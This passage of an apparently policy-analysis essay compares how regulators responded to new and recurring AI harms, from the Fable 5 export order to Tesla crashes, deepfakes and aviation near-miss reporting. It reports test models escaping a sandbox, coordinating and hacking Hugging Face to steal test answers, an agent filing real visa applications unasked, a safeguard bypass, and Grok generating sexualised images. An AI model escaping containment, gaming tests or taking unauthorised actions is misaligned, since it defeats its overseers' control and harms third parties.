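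That ceiling lasted ten days. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 was for a few trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had safeguards that block dangerous requests, was for everybody. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the government, according to Tech Policy Press. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

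The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on regulations about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how this went beyond the department's earlier interpretation of its powers. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let it control such use. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that such letters are fairly common for shipments of computer chips to particular buyers in China, but that this one covered every foreigner in the world and the government did not publish it.

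An administration official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the department acted after another company said it could get past the model's protections. The concern was serious because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a limited bypass might have led to a much broader one. Objections focused on what the bypass had revealed. Ma (2026) reported that a cybersecurity executive who had seen the findings said the research was not aimed at offensive use. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

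Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is easy to repeat, and it creates a problem for the department. If the demonstrated ability was dangerous, an order against one company left it available in other companies' models. If it was not, the order only gave the department time to look for something worse. Time to investigate can be a good reason for a pause, as the first 737 MAX crash showed. But the pause needs to cover only the suspected danger, and comparing a few models on the reported task takes days at most.

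On 26 June the department exempted a group of trusted partners for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the whole order, 18 days after issuing it. Its letter referred to the diversion risks the models "now" presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, which suggests that officials thought the risk had changed, not that they had been wrong. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. The department may have withdrawn the order because the problem was fixed or because it had overreacted, and it is hard to tell which because the letter is unpublished.

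In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and OpenAI agreed without being ordered to.

### Two new harms that drew letters and hearings

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacking group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, according to The BL:UF's *AᵢPOCALYPSE NOW?* (2026). The attackers had succeeded against a few of the targets by the time Anthropic closed the accounts. This was the first publicly known espionage campaign that an AI had largely run. A committee of the House of Representatives invited Anthropic's chief executive to testify, but no binding action became public.

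Spying by computer was already illegal, the hackers were presumably out of reach, and the company had shut off the tool, so regulators had less to do than the headline implied. More than six months later, the June executive order directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Officials could easily have required AI companies to report such misuse to the government, but they did not.

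In the second case, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from a restricted test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board and used it to coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

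Politicians responded to the Hugging Face break-in at great speed and with little force:

- By 23 July a bill in the House would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as reported by Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI with questions about how it secures its tests.
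- On 10 August a Californian official told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's law on advanced models.
- In September two senators, one from each party, demanded answers from OpenAI's chief executive, according to TechSpot.

The letters were of limited use for getting information. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published one asking OpenAI to release its logs by 24 August, but Casar had no order to enforce. OpenAI replied a week late without the logs, and Casar called the reply insufficient.

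A Senate bill came closest to becoming law. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that it was gaining support and might appear within a week. Six days later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of Congress acting before the November elections had essentially gone. By the end of the month, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), Everett and Gold doubted that senators would even introduce a bill before the elections. The election calendar ended the opportunity to legislate in about ten weeks.

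In July, it was reasonable to think that one break-in with no known victims outside a few technology companies might justify no more than an investigation. That position became weaker as similar episodes came to light. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model told to fill in a practice copy of a government form had found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. A new White House task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Three federal agencies published guidance that defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and breaks its operator's controls (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The guidance is voluntary. The federal response therefore became firmer after the repeats, the opposite of what the common claim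 predicts, although it still did not bind anyone.

### Speed, powers and reversals

The days in the table run from the event, or from its disclosure if the public learned of it later. For the order on Fable 5, they run from the model's release.

| New harm or ability | Days to first binding action | Legal basis | How long it lasted | What was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber death, March 2018 | 8 | Old: governor's authority over road tests | Never lifted; Uber left the state | Nothing |
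| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | 10 | Old: European privacy law | 29 days | Block lifted after changes; later fine annulled |
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | 22 | Old: state driving permits | Never lifted; business closed | Nothing |
| Biden robocalls, January 2024 | 16 | Old: state election law, then a 1991 telephone law | Open-ended | Criminal case ended in acquittal |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Under nine weeks | Presidential order, binding on agencies only | Open-ended | An earlier draft, before signing |
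| Fable 5 bypass, June 2026 | 3 | Old: export controls, used in a new way | 18 days | The whole order |
| AI-run espionage, November 2025 | None known | None used | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | None by early November | None used | Not applicable | Not applicable |

All eight incidents were new, so novelty cannot explain why some drew an order within days and others drew letters. The agencies' existing powers explain more of the difference. Uber and Cruise needed a state's permission to drive, which the state could withdraw with one letter. The Garante could stop the processing of data, and Commerce could write to an exporter. OpenAI needed no licence to test its models, so no American agency had an obvious one to suspend. The FCC had to interpret an old statute, and New Hampshire first had to find out who had made the calls.

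No binding step against a company relied on a new law, and most applied only to that company. So these cases do not show legislators panicking and imposing sweeping rules after one AI accident. The Fable order comes nearest to an overreaction, and Italy's block is a debatable case. Arizona's response was too narrow, and the response to the Hugging Face break-in was probably too weak.

### The dispute over warning shots

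These events were small, but many people who worry about advanced AI expect a larger one. They use the term "warning shot" for an event serious enough to make an extreme future risk seem real without itself being a global catastrophe. They disagree about how governments would respond.

Some people expect AI incidents to lead to good regulation because they think the main obstacle is disbelief. In their view, an AI escaping human control sounds like science fiction until it happens. After the Hugging Face break-in, Connor Leahy of Control AI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction, told Fortune (2026) that the incident would strengthen American security officials' wish for controls. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thought it might not bring regulation by itself but counted it among several wake-up moments, including Mythos. That view fits O'Donovan's finding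 that disasters close together have a cumulative effect. By late September Ó hÉigeartaigh was less hopeful, telling the *New York Times* that there were "no adults in this room", as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*.

A study by The Option Space, a publication on AI governance, looks at when past shocks produced international agreements. Chernobyl is the encouraging example. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and within five months governments had agreed two binding treaties, on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and on helping them after one. Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating in 2011 and produced a non-binding action plan. Three Mile Island led to no treaty at all. The study concludes that five conditions made the difference:

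- an existing institution able to bring countries together;
- clear evidence of what caused the harm;
- damage that crossed borders;
- governments whose interests pointed the same way;
- a solution ready to adopt.

Regulating a new harm can take a lot of preparation, as it did with the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that common industrial gases would destroy ozone, and industry lobbied successfully against controls for ten years. The 1985 discovery of the hole over Antarctica led to a treaty in 1987, but by then a United Nations body had built the framework for it and DuPont, a major producer of the gases, had profitable substitutes to sell.

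The five conditions come from a handful of cases, chosen partly because people cite them in debates about AI, and nobody has tested them on other cases. The first treaties after Chernobyl were also modest, covering notification and assistance after an accident. A treaty on reactor safety itself followed only in 1994. A shock may therefore quickly produce agreement on the easy issues, while the harder ones take years.

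AI is poorly prepared for an international agreement when measured against the list. No body has the standing that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 1986, when the Soviet Union was already a member, and the United States and China see themselves as competitors. The espionage campaign crossed borders and its source was fairly clear, but that source was allegedly one of the governments that would have to sign. Slower harms may also be hard to attribute. Bracy reports that Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute told the panel that social media regulators had needed whistleblowers and internal studies before they had enough evidence to act, and that evidence from private conversations with chatbots will be even harder to get.

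Others fear that a shock would produce hasty, bad regulation. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, compares alarm about AI with alarm over the pandemic, but the Patriot Act and Britain's dog law are stronger evidence for this fear. If lawmakers in a hurry take whatever is already drafted, the optimists and those who fear haste have the same reason to write and criticise proposals early.

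The third possibility is that not much happens, even after a large disaster. On the same panel, Simon MacDougall, a privacy executive, said that timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine often matter more than the size of the disaster. Harm to Hugging Face was unlikely to prompt a law, because it is another AI company and cooperated with OpenAI afterwards. If a hospital had cancelled operations, patients, lawyers and local politicians would have become involved. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University told the panel that society has very little tolerance for harm to children. If she is right, the deaths of young chatbot users are more likely to lead to regulation than an escaped model.

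So far, American officials seem to be responding in a way that none of the three camps describes. They have had no licensing law or treaty to use, and when they became alarmed in June 2026, they applied an export statute meant for goods and technology to one company overnight, in a letter they did not publish. Just Security warned that Commerce may have nothing else to use unless the government considers broader safety rules. After a real disaster, officials would probably send such letters faster and to more companies.

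## How regulators met AI harms that kept recurring

Regulators' response to a new AI harm depended mostly on which powers they already had. In five series of recurring AI incidents that people have followed for years, binding action mostly grew as cases accumulated, though it often came late. This is evidence against another part of the common claim, that repetition lowers attention and action until known failures go unanswered. But reporters, lawyers or agencies kept counting cases in all five, so the series are weak evidence about failures that nobody counts.

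### Three explanations for little action

A long run of incidents with few visible official steps can have three explanations:

- Neglect: officials have enough evidence and enough power to act, and don't.
- Routine handling: an existing body deals with each case under existing rules, so no new law or famous order appears.
- Slow proof of cause: officials are looking into the harm but cannot yet show that the AI system caused it.

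Neglect is easiest to recognise when somebody has recommended a cheap precaution and the people who could adopt it have not. Regulators who handle a harm routinely decide each case, usually within months. When the cause takes a long time to prove, there are records of data requests and analyses. An agency that never asks for the data is neglecting the harm, even if nobody has proved the cause. Abraham and colleagues similarly distinguish mitigated from unmitigated endemic harm, but their distinction depends on incident rates rather than on what officials did.

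### Crashes with Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road. On 7 May 2016, a Model S using Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. It was the first publicly known death of this kind. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, opened an inquiry on 28 June 2016 and closed it on 19 January 2017.

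According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. Manufacturers had not designed the automatic brakes of that period to stop for vehicles crossing the road, and Autopilot required the driver's full attention. The agency identified no defect and closed the inquiry, but said this was not a finding that none existed.

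The agency also reported that Teslas' crash rate had fallen by almost 40 per cent after the company installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. Quality Control Systems, a research firm, obtained the data and found in 2019 that the mileage records were incomplete for most of the 43,781 cars. Among the 5,714 with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59 per cent. Those cars may not have been typical, so the 59 per cent figure is unreliable too. But the agency had no good reason to tell the public that Autosteer made driving safer.

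NHTSA's decision to close its first Autopilot inquiry after one crash was defensible, but its delay in opening another is harder to defend. In September 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which had investigated the same crash, recommended that carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the roads they were designed for. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in Florida in almost the same way, under a truck crossing the road. NHTSA sent investigators to individual crashes but opened no new defect inquiry into Autopilot until 13 August 2021, more than four and a half years after closing the first.

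NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) attributes the agency's new inquiry to repeated crashes, eleven since January 2018, in which Teslas had hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. By June 2022 the agency was analysing sixteen such crashes and had closely reviewed 191 others. Where there was video, the emergency scene had been in view for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. Nine of the eleven cars with detailed data had not warned the driver to pay attention until the last minute before the crash.

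The repeated incidents also changed how the agency interpreted the evidence. In 2017 it treated watching the road as the driver's job and noted without objection that drivers could switch Autopilot on anywhere. In 2022 it wrote that driver misuse can still point to a defect if the design makes that misuse foreseeable. A designer should expect a mistake that hundreds of drivers make, even if a single case may be simple carelessness.

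The inquiry ended in April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes. The agency excluded 489 of them for reasons such as missing data or the other driver being at fault. Of the remaining 467, 13 were fatal and killed 14 people. Tesla had recalled all 2,031,220 of its American cars with Autopilot on 12 December 2023, seven years and seven months after the crash near Williston, and sent them software with stronger warnings.

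By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but the recall may not have been very effective. NHTSA had opened a review of the remedy on the day it closed the inquiry. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began. Fortune (2024) reported that one new feature slowed the car more noticeably when Autopilot switched off, but drivers had to turn the feature on themselves. No result of the review appears to be public.

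Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which also handles city streets, has followed a similar course. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because the software could break traffic rules at junctions. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the same type of behaviour, covering 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December there were at least 80 reports, according to the trade site EVMagz, though some of the earlier ones came from a single junction in Maryland.

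A separate inquiry concerns glare, fog and dust, which can blind the cameras. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes and had counted nine, one of them fatal, when it upgraded the inquiry in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened and started work on a software update the day after reporting it. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The agency also suspects that gaps in Tesla's records led the company to report too few crashes.

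By September 2026 carmakers had reported nearly 4,000 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, about 85 per cent of the industry's total, according to Lambert's (2026) calculations in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, on the trade site Electrek. Lambert concedes that Tesla's systems probably also cover the most miles. The number of crashes has risen every year, but this does not show that the systems have become more dangerous, because the number of cars under inquiry grew 46-fold between 2017 and 2024. Mileage data would settle whether they have, but two senators complained in a letter published in June by Senator Markey's office (2026) that NHTSA does not require companies to report it. In July 2026, ten years after the first inquiry, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode as part of the inquiry into poor visibility (*Information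 Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

Some of the delay comes from the time it takes to prove cause. In June 2026 a Tesla drove into a house in Texas and killed a grandmother, and many people suspected the software. A month later investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). An order against Tesla the day after the crash would have punished the wrong party. NHTSA also closes cases for good reasons. It ended an inquiry into Tesla's remote-driving feature because the incidents were few and minor and Tesla had improved the software (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026).

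A court and a state regulator also acted against Tesla. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in 2019. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the word in its Californian marketing, and the DMV announced in February 2026 that it would not suspend the licence (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). The DMV's ruling cost Tesla little and addressed one source of drivers' overconfidence, but the marketing dated from May 2021, more than four years earlier.

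Regulators neglected the series of Tesla crashes for about four years. A slow investigation and a recall of uncertain value followed. Official action clearly increased with the number of crashes.

### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a watch theft he did not commit, after facial recognition software matched his driving-licence photo to a blurry image from a shop camera. His was the first publicly known case of its kind when the *New York Times* reported it that June. Police in Detroit and New Jersey had made the same mistake with two other men in 2019, but those cases became public later in 2020. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* counted at least eight such arrests, and in June 2026 CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number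 at over a dozen.

The true number of wrongful arrests is certainly higher, because police often do not tell suspects that facial recognition software identified them. Nobody publishes the number of searches. In 2023 the head of Clearview AI, which sells one such tool, told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches with it, so the error rate per search could be tiny. The arrests are still unacceptable, since a detective can usually prevent one by checking where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

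The earliest official response came in May 2019, before the first known victim, when San Francisco banned city agencies from using face recognition, mainly because of concerns about surveillance and racial bias. On the day Williams's story appeared, Boston's council voted for a ban, but the vote was already on its agenda. Virginia barred local police from using face recognition in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, in 2022. New Orleans also loosened its ban in 2022, when violent crime was rising. Fear of crime explains these reversals at least as well as boredom with wrongful arrests, though they also resemble the fading of public interest that Downs described.

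Later measures were narrower and targeted arrests based only on a facial recognition match. In June 2024 Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would not make such arrests. A Maryland law that took effect that October also prohibits them. There is still no similar federal law covering the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies.

Some police departments that made wrongful arrests already had the rule in writing. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, the department's own policy treated face recognition matches as leads, not identification. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion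 by AI". The judge also held that the detective does not, at this stage, have the immunity that often protects officers from being sued (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The ruling gives officers a personal reason to follow the rule, at least in that court.

False facial recognition matches can severely harm individuals. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children, and she spent six months in jail over a crime in North Dakota. She is seeking $10 million from the city of Fargo and a detective, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026) reports that she accuses the police of treating the match as sufficient grounds for arrest. A Florida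 man is suing several agencies over a similar arrest, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

Courts deal with these cases one by one, which resembles routine handling, but only years later, after the victim has gone to jail and found a lawyer, and a settlement binds only one city. Most police forces could have adopted the precaution at almost no cost at any time since 2020. The *Washington Post* found 15 departments in 12 states that had arrested people after a match without independent evidence. This is the clearest case of neglect among the five series, though mainly by police forces that regulate themselves.

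### Invented citations in court filings

Language models sometimes make up court decisions, with plausible names and dates. In the first widely known case, *Mata v. Avianca* in New York, two lawyers submitted a brief with six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and on 22 June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of similar rulings from around the world, which grew from about 120 cases in May 2025 to nearly 500 by late October. Some of that growth came from better searching, but Charlotin said he had gone from finding a few cases a month to a few a day.

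Lawyers already had a duty to check what they file, so no legislature had to act. In American federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the procedural rules, which lets a judge punish a lawyer who signs a baseless filing. A judge or clerk can prove the fault in minutes by looking up the cited case. In late 2023, the federal appeals court in New Orleans proposed a rule requiring lawyers to certify that they had checked AI-generated text, but in June 2024 it decided it didn't need one.

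Penalties grew as the cases multiplied. In May 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief in which around nine of 27 citations were wrong. In June the High Court in London referred lawyers to their regulators over a claim in which 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist, and warned that others might face proceedings for contempt of court. In July a federal judge in Alabama remarked that there would be fewer examples to cite if fines and embarrassment worked, removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar.

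Courts routinely dealt with hundreds of these failures case by case, often within weeks. It is unclear whether this is enough. The number of cases kept rising, and many come from people without a lawyer, who have no licence to lose and may never have heard of earlier fines. But far more people were also using chatbots to write legal documents, so the share of documents with these failures may have fallen. The harm is also usually modest, because the other side or the judge catches the error before it determines the outcome. A heavier response, such as a ban on AI in legal work, would probably hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer more than it would help the courts.

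### Sexual deepfakes

In December 2017 the news site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. Deeptrace, a Dutch security company, found 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, and 96 per cent were pornographic and made without consent. Another company counted 95,820 in 2023. Both figures count videos rather than victims and leave out still images, which are much easier to make.

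Official counts can mislead even more. America's clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images in data it was collecting to train AI. The sevenfold jump was therefore a poor measure of growth in deepfakes.

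Virginia extended its law on intimate images to deepfakes in 2019, and most other US states eventually followed. Britain made sharing intimate deepfakes a crime from January 2024, and South Korea criminalised possessing or watching them that autumn. The US Congress passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025, more than seven years after the first report. The Act criminalises publishing intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones, and since 19 May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

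The cases of particular victims moved Congress to act. In January 2024 fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post had about 47 million views, and within days senators introduced a bill to let victims sue. Senator Ted Cruz built support for the Take It Down Act around Elliston Berry, a Texas girl whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her when she was 14. Snapchat had left the images up for nearly nine months, until Cruz's office intervened. The House passed the Act by 409 to 2. Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the 48-hour deadline will lead platforms to delete lawful material without checking, because the Act has few safeguards against false complaints. If they are right, part of the Act goes too far, even though it came long after the harm first appeared.

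The next burst of regulatory activity concerned Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. At the end of December 2025, users of X started asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it published the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia the next day, and both restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. Britain's communications regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January.

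Regulators reacted within days, although the harm had been public for eight years. They moved faster than Congress had in response to thousands of anonymous videos because they could now give orders to a single company with an office, a licence to operate and a feature it could switch off. Self-driving cars were easier to regulate than deepfake tools for the same reason.

The European Union then banned apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. It added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to its AI Act already under negotiation for another purpose. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028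 for AI built into regulated products. Most of those duties would otherwise have started in August 2026. The European Commission's main argument for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

The postponed duties on police face recognition include a rule that police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based on a match alone, which would have protected Williams, Osorio and Lipps. European legislators acted within months on a harm that had just been in the headlines, but delayed protection against this one, which had not. The delay may have been reasonable for duties that depend on technical standards, but a ban on arresting people without further evidence hardly needs them.

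### Chatbots and self-harm

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after confiding for six weeks in a chatbot on an app called Chai. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from letting his family know how he felt. OpenAI denies causing his death. Seven more suits against the company followed on one day in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

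By October 2026, OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, as well as suits from nine states. Florida sued in June, and eight other states sued on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. A lawsuit binds nobody until a court rules or the parties settle, so the growing number of suits does not yet amount to more regulation. In Garcia's case, a judge allowed the suit to proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

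Legislatures acted about two years after the Belgian death. New York passed a law in May 2025 requiring companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not human. California passed a similar law that October, which also gives minors extra protection and lets injured users sue. Senator Steve Padilla had introduced the California bill in January 2025, before Raine's death, so it was the kind of ready proposal that Kingdon's theory calls for. Sixteen days after the Raine family sued, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test chatbots' effects on children.

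It is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Ten or twenty known deaths among them cannot show whether it makes suicide more or less common. It might help many lonely people while harming a few.

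Officials can act on particular failures even when the overall effect is uncertain. A court can read a transcript and decide whether a company should have stopped a conversation with a distressed child, just as it can find a surgeon negligent without knowing whether surgery saves lives on balance. Requirements to recognise a crisis and point the user to help are also cheap to meet and unlikely to do much harm. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by obtaining data the companies already have, such as what users did after a model changed how it answers people in distress. The federal orders of September 2025 began to do this, more than two years after the first report.

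### Whether action grew with the count

The counts below measure different things and come from different sources, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Series | First publicly known case | Count over time | Binding action | Relation to the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla driver assistance | Death in Florida, 2016 | 16 crashes at emergency scenes by June 2022; 467 relevant crashes of all kinds by August 2023; nearly 4,000 reported by September 2026 | Recalls in 2023; Californian ruling on marketing in 2025 | Grew, after four years without a defect inquiry |
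| Face-recognition arrests | Detroit, 2020 | 3 in 2020; at least 8 by January 2025; over a dozen by June 2026 | Local bans from 2019; Detroit settlement and Maryland law in 2024 | Uneven; some early bans loosened |
| Invented citations | New York, 2023 | About 120 by May 2025; nearly 500 by October 2025 | Court sanctions from June 2023 onwards | Grew almost case by case |
| Sexual deepfakes | Reddit, 2017 | 14,678 videos in 2019; 95,820 in 2023 | State laws from 2019; federal law in 2025; blocks of Grok and EU ban in 2026 | Grew, years behind |
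| Chatbots and self-harm | Belgium, 2023 | 1 death in 2023; over a dozen private suits against OpenAI by October 2026 | New York and Californian laws in 2025 | Grew after about two years |

Fatigue with repeated harms does not explain this pattern well. If officials had tired of them, the strongest steps would have come at the start of each series, and only the local bans on face recognition look like that. NHTSA reopened its Autopilot inquiry because the incidents recurred, and judges imposed harsher penalties because earlier ones had not worked.

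### Scattered victims, missing agencies and resistant companies

Some of the delays happened because the victims were scattered. The people police wrongly arrested live in different states, mostly don't know one another, and must each sue a different city. Women in deepfake videos were in a similar position until 2026, when Grok harmed thousands of people at once on one website. Invented citations are scattered across hundreds of courts, but a judge misled by a lawyer can punish that lawyer, so nobody has to organise a campaign.

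The lack of a responsible agency also explains some of the delay, but not all of it. No American body licenses chatbots or supervises how police forces use face recognition, and action there came late, through lawsuits and state laws. But NHTSA could seek a recall from the beginning, and Tesla's cars still went seven and a half years without one. As with General Motors' ignition switch, the agency was slow to recognize separate crashes as signs of one defect.

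Companies' resistance had its clearest effect on public access to information. Lambert found that Tesla has blacked out the crash description as confidential business information in 99.9 per cent of its reports to NHTSA, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota hide almost nothing. Electrek has had to match the reports to local news stories one by one. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), published on The Driven, described crashes identified through this kind of investigation. NHTSA can read the unredacted versions, so the secrecy affects journalists, researchers and victims' lawyers more than the regulator, but it still weakens the public pressure that might have made the agency move faster.

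Industry opposition can also shape what a law contains. On the day California's governor signed the chatbot law, he vetoed a stricter bill that technology companies had campaigned against. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. The governor said it might in effect ban minors from using such tools, a reasonable objection that the industry had also raised. The Take It Down Act, by contrast, met little organised opposition from companies, and several large platforms supported it. It passed almost unanimously, although its takedown rule burdens every platform that hosts users' images.

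Five series are too few to separate these explanations, which often apply together. Chatbot users, for example, are scattered, no agency licenses the products, and the companies are rich. But the best remedy depends on which explanation is right. If scattered victims are the main obstacle, a public count of cases would do more good than a new agency. If the obstacle is a company that withholds data, the agency needs the power to demand it and has to use that power early.

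## Reporting systems and thresholds for repeated failures

Before it can respond to a recurring failure that is getting worse, a regulator has to notice the trend. That requires reports from people who saw the failures, an estimate of how many to expect, a threshold for when the number is too high, and staff to monitor it. Aviation, medicine and finance have worked on this for decades, but the new AI laws borrow little from them.

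### Near-miss reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

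The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then paid NASA to run a confidential reporting system, which opened in April 1976. The FAA stayed out of the daily work because it expected its role as an enforcer to discourage people from reporting, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that worried them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine people or suspend their licences for accidental violations that they report within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or people whom the FAA has penalised in the previous five years.

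Two analysts screen each report within five working days. NASA removes the names, destroys the originals and puts the most useful reports in a public database. It cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so it sends alerts to those with the authority to act. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots had trouble seeing in bad weather. By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports.

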